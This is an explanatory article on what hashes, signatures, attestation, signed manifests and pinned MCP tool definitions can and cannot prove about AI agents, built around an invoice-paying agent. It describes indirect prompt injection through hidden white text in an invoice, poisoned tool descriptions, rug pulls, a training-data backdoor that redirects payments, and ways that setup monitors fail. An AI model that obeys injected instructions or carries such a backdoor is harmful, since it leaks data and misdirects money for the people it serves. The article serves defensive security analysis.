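# Cryptographic fingerprinting of AI agents: what hashes, signatures and attestation can and cannot prove

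## What digests, signatures and attestations state

Cryptographic fingerprinting of AI agents uses hash functions, digital signatures and hardware attestation to identify the software that makes up an agent, record what the agent did, and reveal later changes to either. The basic object is the digest, a short value of fixed length that a computer calculates from some exact bytes and that people often call their fingerprint. Software publishers have long posted digests next to downloads so that people can check the files they received. An agent is software built around a language model, and it can read a document, choose a response and move money with little supervision. The company that runs it, its bank or an auditor may afterwards want evidence of which program did what. Statistical fingerprinting of models, which includes watermarking generated text, is a different technique that looks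 for patterns in a model's output and gives a probability rather than a definite match or mismatch.

### The parts of an agent

In this example, a company runs an agent to pay its suppliers, which makes the company the operator. A supplier emails an invoice for forty chairs, totalling 4,800 euros. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, puts the invoice text in a prompt below the company's standing instructions (the system prompt) and passes the prompt to the model. The model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers, and the code that computes with them. It returns text requesting a call to a payment tool, with an account number and an amount. The harness makes the call, and the bank transfers the money. The model and harness run on a host, meaning a machine and its system software. The payment tool may run elsewhere, and the harness may reach it through the Model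 Context Protocol (MCP), a common protocol that agents use to discover and call external tools.

Two more components matter for evidence. A gateway, if the company has one, sits between the harness and the tools and can check, record or block calls. For each action, a recorder writes and signs a record called a receipt.

"The agent" can refer to any of three things that *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes: the trained model, which a hash of the weights can identify; the configured agent, which a hash of the system prompt can help identify; and the process running at a given moment. The same weights might serve both the accounts agent and a customer-service chatbot. A digest of the weights is identical for both, and for every other copy of those weights. The harm an agent can do depends heavily on its tools. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) describes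 each tool call as an authenticated action under the agent's own credentials. A fingerprint of the model alone therefore omits much of what determines where the 4,800 euros go.

### Digests

A hash function takes a string of bits of practically any length and returns one of fixed length, called a digest. SHA-256, a common choice, returns 256 bits. If somebody changes the amount on an invoice, the chance that the file's digest changes is "very high", according to the standard for the SHA family from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Opening the file and saving it again may also change the digest, even if every figure on the page stays the same, because the function works on the file's bytes, not their meaning.

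There are far more possible inputs than 256-bit outputs, so different files with the same digest must exist. A digest is useful because nobody can find them. Dang (2012), in *Recommendation for Applications Using Approved Hash Algorithms*, a NIST guideline, defines the properties that matter most here:

- Collision resistance: it is computationally infeasible to find any two different inputs x and x′ for which H(x) = H(x′).
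- Second-preimage resistance: given an input x, it is computationally infeasible to find a different x′ for which H(x′) = H(x).

(A third property, preimage resistance, means that nobody can work back from a randomly chosen digest to an input that produces it.)

Second-preimage resistance and collision resistance differ in who picks the first input. *Computer Security*, a set of university lecture slides (Jacobs and Daemen, 2017), uses the example of a contract for 300,000 euros. Alice and Bob sign a printed digest of the contract, and a notary files the paper. If Bob can then create another contract with the same digest for 500,000 euros, he can sue Alice and offer the notary's paper as evidence. Second-preimage resistance stops him because he has to match a contract that already exists. Collision resistance is needed to stop someone who writes both documents, such as a dishonest supplier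 who looks for two invoices with the same digest, one for 4,800 euros and one for 48,000, then submits the smaller one for approval and produces the larger one later.

Finding a collision takes much less computation than finding a second preimage, because the attacker can choose both inputs. Dang puts the expected work for SHA-256 at 2¹²⁸ operations for a collision and between 2²⁰¹ and 2²⁵⁶ for a second preimage, depending on the length of the message. Even 2¹²⁸ operations would take about ten trillion years on a machine that computed 10¹⁸ digests a second. Signatures need resistance to both attacks, so a hash function used for signatures is only as strong as its collision resistance. The older SHA-1, whose collision resistance Dang put below 80 bits in 2012, was therefore unfit for general-purpose signatures but still adequate for the keyed codes described below.

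Cryptographers expect these strengths because years of attacks have failed, but nobody has proved them. Even defining collision resistance is awkward for a single fixed function like SHA-256, because a short program that prints a collision certainly exists, although nobody knows it. Theorists usually work with families of functions and a random key instead. Rogaway and Shrimpton's *Cryptographic Hash-Function Basics* uses seven definitions to cover the three properties.

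A more important limit in practice is that computing a plain digest requires no secret. A fraudster who replaces the invoice can also compute h2 and store it in place of h1. The comparison is reliable only if the verifier (the party that checks the evidence and need not trust whoever produced it) got h1 by a route the fraudster does not control.

### Keyed codes and signatures

A message authentication code (MAC) brings in a secret key K. Sönmez Turan and Brandão (2024), in *Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)*, a NIST draft, specify a construction that applies the hash function twice:

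HMAC(K, M) = H((K₀ ⊕ opad) || H((K₀ ⊕ ipad) || M))

M is the message, and K₀ is the key K adjusted to the hash function's block size, which is 512 bits for SHA-256. ipad and opad are fixed padding patterns, ⊕ is bitwise exclusive-or, and || joins two strings. The sender computes this value, called the tag, and sends it with the message. The receiver repeats the calculation with its own copy of K and compares the result with the tag.

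Suppose the company and its bank share a secret key K. If a payment order arrives with a correct tag and the bank knows it did not write the order itself, it can conclude that someone else with the key did, presumably the company. An outside auditor cannot conclude this, because the tag does not show whether the company or the bank produced it. The auditor would also need K to check the tag, and with K could make tags too. Sönmez Turan and Brandão make the general point that a MAC's assurance does not transfer to third parties.

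Shared credentials cause the same problem in ordinary agent deployments. Otsuka and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Gravitee in which 45.6% of organisations used shared API keys, the secret strings that programs present to online services, for their agents. If five agents use one key, a service that receives only the key cannot identify which one ordered a payment.

A digital signature does not require the signer and verifier to share a secret. The signer keeps a private key secret, and anyone may have the matching public key. For most of the approved algorithms, the signer hashes the message and applies the private key to the digest, and the verifier uses the public key to check the resulting signature against the message.

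| | Who can produce it | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Digest | Anyone who has the bytes | Anyone who has the bytes and a reliable copy of the digest |
| MAC | Anyone who holds the secret key | Only holders of the same key, each of whom could have produced it |
| Signature | Whoever can use the private key | Anyone who has the message and the public key |

If the recorder signs its receipts, an auditor can check them without being able to sign new ones. Signatures are therefore well suited to evidence that has to convince outsiders, and NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) lists this use among their purposes.

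The arithmetic, however, only connects a message to a key. NIST calls this arithmetic signature verification and distinguishes it from signature validation, which also requires assurance about the key. In NIST's example, a person who has generated a working key pair can sign anything and claim that the US President signed it. A fraudster could likewise generate a key pair, sign a forged invoice and attach the public key to the email, and the check would succeed. The verifier therefore needs a trusted key, which is a public key obtained through a channel independent of the evidence. The company might have taken the supplier's key from the contract they signed in person, or from a certificate, in which a certification authority vouches that the key belongs to a particular party.

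Certificates can mislead too. If the authority does not make applicants prove they hold the private key, a rival firm might register its own name against the supplier's public key and then claim the supplier's invoices as its own. Whoever generates a key pair for someone else also knows the private key and can sign as the owner, so an outside provider that generates the recorder's key could sign as the recorder.

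NIST's overview page *Digital Signatures* lists a signature's first assurance as "the claimed signatory signed the information". That holds only while the signatory controls the private key. On a compromised host, where an attacker or a dishonest operator controls the operating system, valid signatures can appear on records that the recorder would never have written. It is safer to read a valid signature as showing only that a particular key signed particular bytes.

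Signatures also weaken over time. NIST does not expect the algorithms in its 2023 standard (RSA, ECDSA and EdDSA) to withstand attacks by a large quantum computer. In August 2024, the US Secretary of Commerce approved two standards for signatures designed to withstand such attacks. The recorder's choice of signature algorithm therefore matters to an operator who needs to use receipts as evidence in court in twenty years.

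### Attester, verifier and relying party

So far the evidence has concerned bytes that somebody hands over. The bank may have a different question, namely whether the machine that sends it payment orders is running the software that the company claims to run. Remote attestation is the usual approach. In January 2023 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, published a common vocabulary for it as RFC 9334, an informational document. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, assign three main roles:

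- The attester produces evidence about itself.
- The verifier appraises that evidence under a policy, typically by comparing it with reference values, and issues a result.
- The relying party uses the result to make a decision of its own.

In the invoice example, the company's host is the attester and the bank is the relying party. The verifier could be a separate service or the bank itself, since one organisation may fill several roles. The evidence would include measurements, which are digests of software that the system computes as it loads the software, before running it. Suppose the harness developer publishes h3 as the digest of the current release. The verifier checks the signature on the evidence, finds h3 in it and reports a match, and the bank decides whether that is enough to accept payment orders. The RFC's opening examples include a nearly identical case, in which a bank's backend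 refuses to transact with a system that is not known to be in a good state.

The attestation result can reach a relying party in two ways. In the RFC's passport model, the attester sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a result and presents it to relying parties. In the background-check model, the attester sends its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier and receives the result.

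A program that reported on itself could report anything, so the RFC divides the attester into a target environment, which is examined, and an attesting environment, which collects information about it. These can form layers. Code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, which measures the operating-system kernel, which might then measure an application such as the harness. No evidence exists for the code or hardware at the bottom, so the verifier depends on an endorser, usually the manufacturer, to vouch that it measures and signs correctly. An attestation report, which is a statement of measurements signed with a key rooted in hardware or in a cloud provider's platform, therefore always depends on someone else's assurance. This is also true for a trusted execution environment (TEE), a processor-isolated area meant to protect code and data even from the host's operating system.

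The RFC defines a claim as "a piece of asserted information". It also distinguishes trustworthiness, which is a quality of the other system, from trust, which is a choice one makes about that system. A verifier can give the bank grounds for its choice, but the bank still decides whether to trust the system.

### Six claims that are easy to confuse

When somebody describes an agent's records as "verified", any of these might be meant:

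1. These bytes are unchanged.
2. This key signed them.
3. This record came before that one.
4. Nothing is missing.
5. The content is true.
6. The behaviour is harmless.

These properties don't always depend on the ones before them, since an invoice can be true even if nobody signed it. Each can also hold while the next one fails.

A matching digest shows that a file has not changed since someone computed the first digest, but it doesn't cover anything that happened earlier. For example, the harness stored the invoice's digest, h1, when the invoice arrived. Six months later, an auditor hashes the file, gets h1 again and correctly concludes that it is the file that came in. But the invoice came from a fraudster who had copied the supplier's letterhead, and the supplier's key never signed it.

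Valid signatures do not prove the order in which documents were signed. Suppose company policy requires a manager's approval before any payment. The auditor finds an approval signed with the manager's key and a payment receipt signed with the recorder's key, and both signatures verify under trusted keys. But the agent paid on Monday, and the manager noticed on Tuesday and signed an approval dated Monday. The signature covers the date, but it is valid whatever date the manager enters. If the payment receipt had contained the approval's digest, the auditor could have concluded that the approval existed before the receipt, because nobody can include the digest of a document that does not exist yet. In a hash chain, each record contains the digest of the previous one, which establishes the order of the whole log but not the time each record was made.

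A correct sequence of records may still have gaps. Suppose the approval and the receipt are properly linked, but the agent also made another payment of 9,000 euros by a route that bypassed the recorder. No receipt exists for that payment, yet the links between the existing records are intact, so an auditor who checks them all finds no fault. To discover the unrecorded payment, the auditor needs a source outside the log, such as the bank statement.

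Even a complete log can contain false claims. If a supplier signs an invoice for chairs it never delivered, the log preserves that false claim exactly, even when every call has a receipt and the receipts match the bank statement to the cent. Statements about agents themselves have the same weakness. In Google's Agent2Agent protocol, an agent can publish a signed Agent Card that lists its skills and how to reach it. Otsuka and colleagues point out that these cards are self-declared, so a malicious operator can sign any description, and no third party attests to the model behind the agent.

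Last, suppose that the chairs arrived, the price is right and the account belongs to the supplier. The invoice also contains a line of white text on a white background, telling the model to attach the company's full list of payees to the payment message. The model complies, and the supplier receives the list. Nothing stated in the invoice is false, since an instruction is neither true nor false, and the receipt accurately records the call, including the attachment. Kurtz and Krawiecka name documents and emails among the channels for this kind of attack, called indirect prompt injection. Otsuka and colleagues write that during such an attack the token is correctly signed, the model's hash matches and every cryptographic check passes while the agent follows an adversary's instructions. A TEE would not help, because it would run the same unmodified code on the same poisoned input. Otsuka and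 colleagues call it a category error to assume that "cryptographic correctness implies semantic correctness", and they leave open whether cryptography could ever prove an agent's intent.

Harm can occur without an attacker. Otsuka and colleagues note that the same weights can give different outputs for the same input. A model that has read a thousand invoices correctly may therefore misread 4,800 as 48,000 on the next one. The receipt for that payment would still be authentic, correctly placed in the log, and accurate about what the agent did.

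## Fingerprints of agent code, model weights and prompts

The accounts agent consists of many files. They contain the harness's code, the model's weights, the settings, the system prompt and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model reads. An auditor checking whether the company ran the version it had approved needs one fingerprint for the whole set and a way to find any file that differs, both of which a signed manifest provides.

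### A signed manifest, step by step

Suppose the company's security team approves a version of the agent on 1 March. A release program then:

1. lists every file in the agent's directory by its path;
2. hashes each file;
3. writes the paths and digests into one list, in a fixed order and format, and hashes the list;
4. signs the list with the company's release key.

For files f₁ to fₙ at paths p₁ to pₙ, this gives

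M = [(p₁, H(f₁)), (p₂, H(f₂)), …, (pₙ, H(fₙ))]

m = H(M)

M is the manifest. Its 32-byte digest m identifies the whole version, so the recorder could put m in each receipt. The files must be listed in a fixed order because the same files in another order would give a different m. The manifest must also pair each digest with its path, because the digests alone would not reveal that two files had swapped names. For example, if the directory holds a test prompt that lets the agent pay any account and a production prompt that does not, swapping their names changes what the agent does but not the digests of the files.

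At installation, the verifier checks the signature on M with a trusted key, hashes the files that arrived, and compares the hashes with the entries in M. It checks the signature first because anyone who can alter a file can usually alter an unsigned list too. The comparison fails if any file is missing, extra or changed. The program that launches the harness can repeat the check at every start. The installation check detects files that changed on their way to the host, and the check at start also detects later changes, such as a prompt edited on disk.

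Package managers, the programs that install software libraries, use a related file called a lockfile. It is created on the installing side and records each installed component and its digest, so that the next installation can require the same ones. If the lockfile is unsigned, the package manager can still detect a changed download, unless an attacker has also edited the lockfile to match.

### Hashing and signing large models

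Weights are awkward to hash because of their size. SHA-256 works through a file from beginning to end, and each step needs the result of the previous one. At one gigabyte a second, a 140-gigabyte file takes 140 seconds. Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing*, the documentation for part of an open-source signing library, describes a way round this. By default the library computes one digest per file, but it can also cut files into pieces of one gigabyte and hash the pieces in parallel. Sixteen processor cores would then need about nine seconds, if the disk could keep up. The manifest grows, since it now lists 140 digests for that file, but these add only 4,480 bytes. (BLAKE3, a newer hash function that the library supports, already works in parallel, so the library does not cut files up for it.)

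A list of digests for the pieces of a file differs from a single digest of the whole file, even though both describe the same bytes. The signer and verifier therefore have to use the same settings. The library can also detect these settings during verification.

They also have to agree on which files to leave out. By default the library skips four paths used by the version-control system git and the code-hosting site GitHub: .git/, .gitattributes, .github/ and .gitignore. Users can exclude others, such as README.md. The documentation describes skipped files as ones that don't affect the model's behaviour or won't ship with it. The default list is reasonable for weights but risky for an agent. The coding assistant GitHub Copilot, for example, can take its instructions from a file inside .github/, so a company that signed a coding agent's directory with the default settings would leave those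 instructions unsigned.

In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published a formal specification for the signature file, called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that one OMS signature can cover weights, configuration files, tokenizers and datasets together. The signature sits in a separate file, so signing does not alter the model. According to the main documentation page for Sigstore's *model_signing* library, a verifier checks the signature, recovers the signed manifest, hashes the model on disk, and then compares the hashes with the manifest.

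OMS works with company certificates, self-signed certificates, bare key pairs and a "keyless" method from Sigstore, an open-source signing project. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends the keyless method as the default. The developer or training program first proves its identity through OpenID Connect, the system behind many "log in with" buttons. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate that ties a signing key to that identity for a short time, long enough to sign one model. A public log stores the signature and certificate so people can still check the signature after the certificate expires.

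With the keyless method, a verifier does not need to obtain the developer's public key but must know whose signature to expect. For its Granite models, for example, IBM tells users to check for the identity Granite.Preview@ibm.com and names the login provider. Someone who accepted any valid Sigstore signature would learn only that somebody with an account had signed the files. Even a signature from the expected identity shows only that someone able to log in as that identity signed these exact files. That could be a thief with the password, though IBM could discover the unauthorised signature by monitoring Sigstore's log.

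Some large publishers routinely sign their models. NVIDIA, for example, signs every version of the models it hosts in its NGC catalogue. But Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* acknowledges that signing tools "leave it up to the user to enforce verification" at deployment, and introduces an add-on to address this for Kubernetes, a system that runs software on clusters of machines. OpenSSF also proposes that model hubs, the sites where developers share models, verify signatures themselves and display a "signed" status. That status would cover only the hub's copy, so the company would still have to check the copy on its own disk.

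### Build provenance and reproducible builds

The manifest contains h3, the digest of the harness release. A compiled harness is hard to read, and h3 does not identify the source code used to build it. A reviewer could approve the source in the public repository, and malware on the developer's build machine could then add code that sends a copy of every invoice to a stranger.

Build provenance is a signed statement about how a file came to exist. in-toto's *Statement layer specification* defines a common format with a subject, which lists files by name and digest, a predicate, which contains information about them, and a separate field for the predicate's type. The OMS signature uses the same format for its list of model files. For builds, the usual predicate comes from SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework for protecting software on its way from source to user. The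 harness's provenance might state, in effect, that build service B produced the file with digest h3 from commit c of repository R, using specified settings. A commit is a saved state of the source code, which git also identifies by a digest.

The verifier checks B's signature with a trusted key, checks that R is the expected repository, and compares h3 with the digest of the file it received. It can then conclude that this history came from B. Whether the history is reliable depends on how well B is secured, which SLSA grades. At Build Level 1, provenance exists but may be easy to forge. At Level 2, a hosted build service generates and signs it. Level 3 requires the service to isolate builds from one another and keep the signing key out of reach of the build's own steps.

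Reproducible builds reduce the need to trust B. The developer arranges the build so that the same source, tools and settings always produce the same bytes. This takes work, because compilers may embed the build time, and file order or library versions may vary between machines. An auditor can then build commit c on a separate machine and check whether the digest is h3. If several independent parties get h3, an attacker could have tampered with the result only by corrupting all their builds or something they share, such as the compiler. The matching digest links the build to source code that people can read. They may still not read it, or may miss a well-hidden back door, and signed releases of tools have the same problem.

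Weights have no counterpart to this. Repeating a large training run is expensive, and parallel hardware often adds numbers in a different order from run to run, which changes the rounding and so the final bytes. Even if an auditor reproduced the weights exactly, nobody could tell from the training code and data how the model will treat a particular invoice. Provenance for a model could still identify the training job and its inputs. When Sigstore launched version 1.0 of its library, it listed trusted provenance for machine learning as a future step.

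### Two designs for agents

Model signing was built for files that seldom change. The instructions that steer an agent are easier to edit and often get less care. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) examined 10,008 public GitHub repositories and found 6,145 configuration files for coding agents. About 58% of these had never been revised after being added, but half were at most about four months old, so many had had little time to change. The paper's main result is that 10.1% of the 30,581 configuration files it tracked were exact copies of files in other, independent repositories. This is weak evidence about agent instructions in particular, because 24,436 of the 30,581 files are scripts for GitHub's automation service.

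Madatha's system, Rel(AI)Build, treats an agent's definition (its prompt, permitted tools and related settings) as a software package. The installer fetches a definition from a registry, recomputes its SHA-256 digest and stops if the digest differs from the recorded one. It then writes a lockfile recording what it installed and where each item came from, and adds an HMAC, the keyed code from the earlier example of the bank and the company.

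By default, the system derives the HMAC key from the lockfile's location on the machine, and any process running under the same user account can read it. If a colleague accidentally damages the lockfile while merging two versions, the stamp will no longer match, but malware running under the accounts clerk's login can replace a digest and compute a valid stamp. Madatha therefore claims only that the stamp detects accidental or automated corruption. An organisation could substitute a proper signing key, but the reference version does not yet support one. Madatha also describes the system as aligned with SLSA Build Level 2, which seems generous because the listed features do not include provenance signed by a hosted build service.

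In tests, Madatha altered ten definitions after the system had recorded their digests, and the installer rejected all ten. Madatha acknowledges that this confirms only that a hash check detects a changed hash, and does not show how the system would perform in the field.

Rel(AI)Build also includes a looser kind of fingerprint, for judging how much a prompt has drifted from a version that a person reviewed. It compares the sets of distinct words A and B in the two versions using Jaccard similarity:

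J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Adding k new words to a prompt with n distinct words gives J = n/(n + k). If someone adds one fraudulent account number to a prompt of 100 distinct words, J is 100/101, or about 0.99, and the system rates any score of 0.80 or higher as low risk. The prompt's SHA-256 hash would change, but it would change just as much if someone added an extra space. The similarity score can help a reviewer sort through many routine edits, but a high score is not evidence that the prompt is safe.

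*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) describes a system for agents in different organisations that send each other requests. The system checks an agent when it receives work. Before the first agent's model runs, a monitor compares the model, a web-search tool and the SHA-256 digest of the system prompt with the approved ones. Any mismatch blocks the request.

The system was tested in a simulated group of eight organisations. Each attack had 75 planned trials, with each of five wordings run three times on each of five models. The table gives the share of attempts that failed for three attacks on the agent's setup and for prompt injection.

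| Attack | Stopped without the setup check | Stopped with it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone substitutes another model | 0% | 100% |
| Someone replaces the web-search tool | 81% | 100% |
| Someone alters the system prompt | 27% | 100% |
| Data contains hidden instructions | 52% | 52% |

Attacks that failed without the check usually failed because the model refused to comply. The substituted model simply performed its task, so nothing in its behavior revealed the substitution.

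The 100% figures are less impressive than they look because each attack changed exactly what the monitor compared. The monitor hashes only the prompt. It identifies the tool by its module and function names, so an edit inside a function that kept its name would pass. The models included GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, whose weights are unpublished, so for those the monitor can compare only a name or setting. Comparing the model and tool also took just 0.2 microseconds, far too little time to read any weights.

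Nguyen and Husain do not claim that the check would survive an attack on the machine. The monitor runs in the same process as the agent, and whoever controls the host can alter the monitor, the approved values or the comparison. They did not measure program binaries, containers or the host. Their simulation does not sign the results, because the same process produces and checks them and a signature would add nothing.

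Nguyen and Husain also released an installable package whose design goes further. The calling organisation's certificate authority puts the approved model, tools and prompt digest into the agent's identity token, and each request carries a signed report of what the agent is running now. A bank receiving the request could compare the two. But the caller's host writes the report, so the bank would detect an unauthorised prompt on an uncompromised host but could miss one on a compromised host. They suggest hardware-rooted measurement as a remedy but have not built it. The test results come from the simulation, not this package.

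### From the checked file to the running agent

A manifest describes files as they were when somebody hashed them. Suppose the launcher finds the accounts agent's prompt file correct at 9:00, and an intruder adds a line to it at 9:05. The harness rereads the file for every invoice, so an invoice processed at 9:10 goes to the model with the intruder's line above it. Security engineers call this a gap between time of check and time of use. The harness can close this gap for a short file by reading the file into memory once, hashing those bytes, and building every prompt from them.

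Weights are harder to check because some programs load parts of a large file only when they need them. Linux's fs-verity feature stores a tree of digests for a read-only file, and the kernel checks each block against the tree when it reads the block from disk. This prevents an intruder with an ordinary user account from slipping in altered weights after the file has been checked. It does not stop an intruder who controls the kernel, who could also change the weights in memory, which file checks don't cover.

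A similar gap opens if the program checks one file and runs another. Rel(AI)Build converts each definition into the formats of seven coding tools, and the tools read the converted files. The HMAC stamp refers to the digest of the original definition, so someone who edits only a converted file can change the agent's instructions without invalidating the stamp. In Nguyen and Husain's simulation, the setup check runs once, when a request enters the group. If the first agent passes the work to a second, the monitor does not check the second agent's model or prompt. Nguyen and Husain say a real deployment should check the receiving agent at each organisation.

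Much of what determines the agent's behaviour does not exist at approval time. The model's reply depends on the whole prompt, and only the standing instructions come from the manifest. The invoice, the results of tool calls and any notes the agent keeps from earlier work are added later. The harness can hash the invoice on arrival, as it did to get h1, and later establish which bytes it put in the prompt. It cannot compare h1 with an approved value, because nobody could approve an invoice before the supplier wrote it. This is why the setup check made no difference to prompt injection in Nguyen and Husain's tests. Coding agents have the same weakness when they open someone else's project. Madatha warns that a copied repository can carry its own instruction files, and that checking the company's installed definitions does not protect against them.

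A system prompt can change from run to run. If the harness inserts today's date, the digest of the finished prompt changes daily and won't match a fixed reference. The company can approve the template instead and have the recorder log the inserted values separately, but then someone has to check that those values are harmless.

If the company rents its model from a provider, it has no weights to hash. The harness sends a request with a model's name, and the provider returns text and perhaps the same name. The provider might have replaced the weights behind that name, or might serve a compressed version to save money, and every digest in the manifest would still match. The manifest should list such a model only by name, without implying that anyone has verified it. Madatha places the provider's systems outside the scope of Rel(AI)Build for the same reason. Evidence about which hosted model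 answered has to come from the provider or from the answers.

Finally, the weights may be exactly the ones their developer signed and still be bad. Suppose an attacker slips a few hundred invoices into the data used to train the accounts model. Each contains an unusual payment phrase and is paired with an example answer that sends the money to the same account. The trained model handles ordinary invoices well but sends money to that account when the phrase appears. The developer, unaware of this, hashes and signs the weights, and the signature then protects the poisoned weights from alteration. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* lists model and dataset poisoning among the attacks that signing can help prevent. Signing can help when somebody swaps in a poisoned file afterwards, but not when the poisoning happened before signing.

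More detailed provenance would partly close this gap. Sharif notes in an Internet-Draft, which is a proposal and not an adopted standard, that Sigstore's signatures on model files do not cover where the training data came from. In June 2025, Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues wrote that OpenSSF was working to add this information to the OMS format, along with the model's version and the hardware used. A signed list of training files would not show that the files were harmless, but if someone later discovered the poisoned invoices, the developer could look up their digests to find which models were trained on them.

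## Fingerprints of tools, and signed tools that do harm

A signed manifest covers the files on the company's own disk. The payment tool may run on a payment firm's machine, where the company cannot hash anything. The harness receives only text from the tool, first its definition and later the results of calls. The harness can fingerprint the definition, and the company can also fingerprint the tool's program if it runs locally, but a harmful tool can match both fingerprints.

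### How a tool's description steers the model

A program that offers tools through MCP is an MCP server, and the part of the harness that talks to it is the client. The client requests the server's list of tool definitions. The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), gives each definition a name, a plain-language description, and an input schema, which sets out the parameters the tool expects. A definition may also include a display title, icons, an output schema and annotations about the tool's behaviour. For the accounts agent, the payment server might return the name pay_supplier, the description "Pays an approved invoice by bank transfer", and a schema with an account number and an amount.

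The harness puts this text in the prompt because the model needs it to choose a tool and fill in its parameters. The model reads the payment firm's description alongside the company's instructions. If somebody adds a sentence to that description telling the model to attach the full list of payees to every payment, the model may comply, as it did with the white text on the invoice, even though the program code is unchanged.

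*MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, notes that the protocol does not validate tool descriptions and that most monitoring systems do not display them. The input schema can also hold a description of each parameter, so a harmful sentence could appear in the description of a parameter such as "amount".

A description can even affect how the model uses tools on other servers. In one of the catalogue's scenarios, a weather tool's definition contains an instruction to add a hidden recipient to every email the model sends. The weather server never contacts the email tool, and the logs record only an ordinary message sent through the legitimate tool. Checking the email tool's definition would reveal nothing wrong. The harness therefore has to check every definition that enters the prompt, including those of tools the agent never calls.

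Annotations are no safer, because a server can mark a tool as read-only and nothing in the protocol ensures that this is accurate. According to a March 2026 post on the protocol's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026), its designers compromised by treating every annotation as a hint, which clients must distrust by default and weigh according to what they know about the server.

### Pinning a definition

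The simplest protection is pinning, in which the harness keeps the digest of the definition that someone approved and refuses any other. It works like this:

1. The harness fetches the definition D and writes it in a fixed order and format, as for a manifest.
2. A person reads D and approves it.
3. The harness stores h4 = H(A, D), where A is the server's address.
4. Whenever the harness fetches the definition again, it repeats the calculation. If the result is h4, the definition goes to the model. If not, the harness holds it back and shows the person the old and new text.

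The fingerprint calculation includes the server's address because tool names need to be unique only within one server. The specification also warns clients not to rely on a server's self-reported name, because another server may use the same one.

Suppose the company approves pay_supplier on 1 March. In June an intruder takes over the payment server and adds the sentence about the list of payees. The next definition the harness fetches hashes to h5, which differs from h4, so the harness blocks the new text before the model reads it. Security researchers call this kind of change to an approved tool a rug pull.

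A small open-source program, mcpseal, works in much this way. It launches each configured server, hashes the name, description and input schema of every tool, and writes the digests to a lock file. A proxy between client and server blocks calls if a description or input schema changes. If a harness also gives the model each tool's output schema or annotations, the digest would need to cover those fields too. Otherwise, an intruder could put the sentence there.

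Clients are often advised to compare digests at the start of each session. According to the list of changes published with its July 2026 specification, the Model Context Protocol (2026) no longer has sessions, so the client must compare digests at another time. The obvious choice is when any new list of tools arrives, before the model sees it. Each list now comes with a suggested lifetime, five minutes in the specification's example, during which the client can reuse it. Reuse does no harm because the harness has already checked that text.

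The client should not wait for the server to announce a change. Under the July rules, the client must subscribe to these notices, and even then the specification only recommends that servers send them. An intruder who controls the server can withhold them. An outside auditor can't reliably make the comparison either, because the specification lets the set of tools vary with the caller's credentials, so an auditor who logs in separately may get a different list from the one the harness got.

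Pinning still depends on the first approval, because it preserves any harmful sentence that nobody noticed on 1 March. Later approvals are also a weak point, since even a corrected typo requires one. If a provider edits its descriptions every week, the clerk will get used to clicking "approve". Shen and colleagues list this fatigue as a separate threat, because an attacker can place one dangerous request among many routine ones.

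The bigger gap is that the digest doesn't cover the code behind the definition. The payment firm, or an intruder on its server, can rewrite the program that runs when the harness calls pay_supplier without changing the definition. The new program might pay the supplier as before but also send a copy of every order to a competitor. The digest would still be h4, and the harness would not detect the change because it handles only requests and replies. Assay (2026), an open-source project that adds a digest of the tool definition to its records of agents' decisions, states in its plan that the digest does not make a tool safe and adds no "implementation truth".

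With a local server, the company can do better because it has the package and can hash every file in it. But Shen and colleagues describe a server that loads its main code from an outside website each time it runs, so whoever controls the website can replace that code without changing any of the hashed files.

### Signed and versioned definitions

When the company first encounters a tool, it has no earlier digest to compare. An attacker could run a server that offers pay_supplier with the payment firm's description and schema copied word for word. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes an extension to MCP called the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface. The provider signs the whole definition, including a version number and the permissions the tool needs, and the client checks the signature with the provider's public key. An attacker who copies the text cannot produce the signature.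 The client still needs a trusted key, which might come with the harness software or from a trusted key registry.

If the signature is invalid, the client rejects the definition. If it is valid, the client looks for a version the user approved earlier, and in the sample code that Bhatt and colleagues give, the next step depends on what it finds:

| Definition received | What the client does |
|---|---|
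| First one for this tool | Asks the user |
| Higher version number | Asks the user |
| Same version number, different digest | Logs tampering and asks the user |
| Lower version number | Logs a warning and leaves the decision to local policy |

The last row needs attention because an old definition may have a known weakness and its signature stays valid, so an attacker who saved a copy can offer it again. The sample code has only a comment where the policy should go. If a developer copied the code without adding a policy, the client would log the warning and then store the older version as approved.

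A pin lets the client detect that a tool's definition has changed, and a signature also lets it check whether the change came from someone who could use the provider's key. An intruder who takes over the payment server therefore can't get an altered definition past the signature check unless the firm kept its signing key there too.

Researchers use "tool poisoning" and similar terms for different attacks. Bhatt and colleagues use "tool poisoning" for a tool that poses as another provider's, which a signature can expose. Shen and colleagues use "tool description poisoning" for hidden instructions to the model, which a provider can sign as easily as anything else.

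To counter rug pulls, Bhatt and colleagues require a new signed version after any change to what a tool does. The definition can also contain a digest of the provider's API contract, a document that lists the operations the service behind the tool offers and their format. If the provider adds an operation, the contract's digest changes and the user has to approve the tool again. But these measures can miss a change to the server's code, as their own example of a rug pull shows. A user approves version 1.0 of a tool called Daily Wallpaper. The provider later changes the server's code, but not the version number, so that the tool also searches the user's documents for financial words and uploads what it finds. This change need not alter the definition or the contract. A provider willing to steal documents is unlikely to obey a rule about version numbers, so the rule mainly helps with honest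 providers and with outsiders who lack the signing key.

### What the protocol and its registry require

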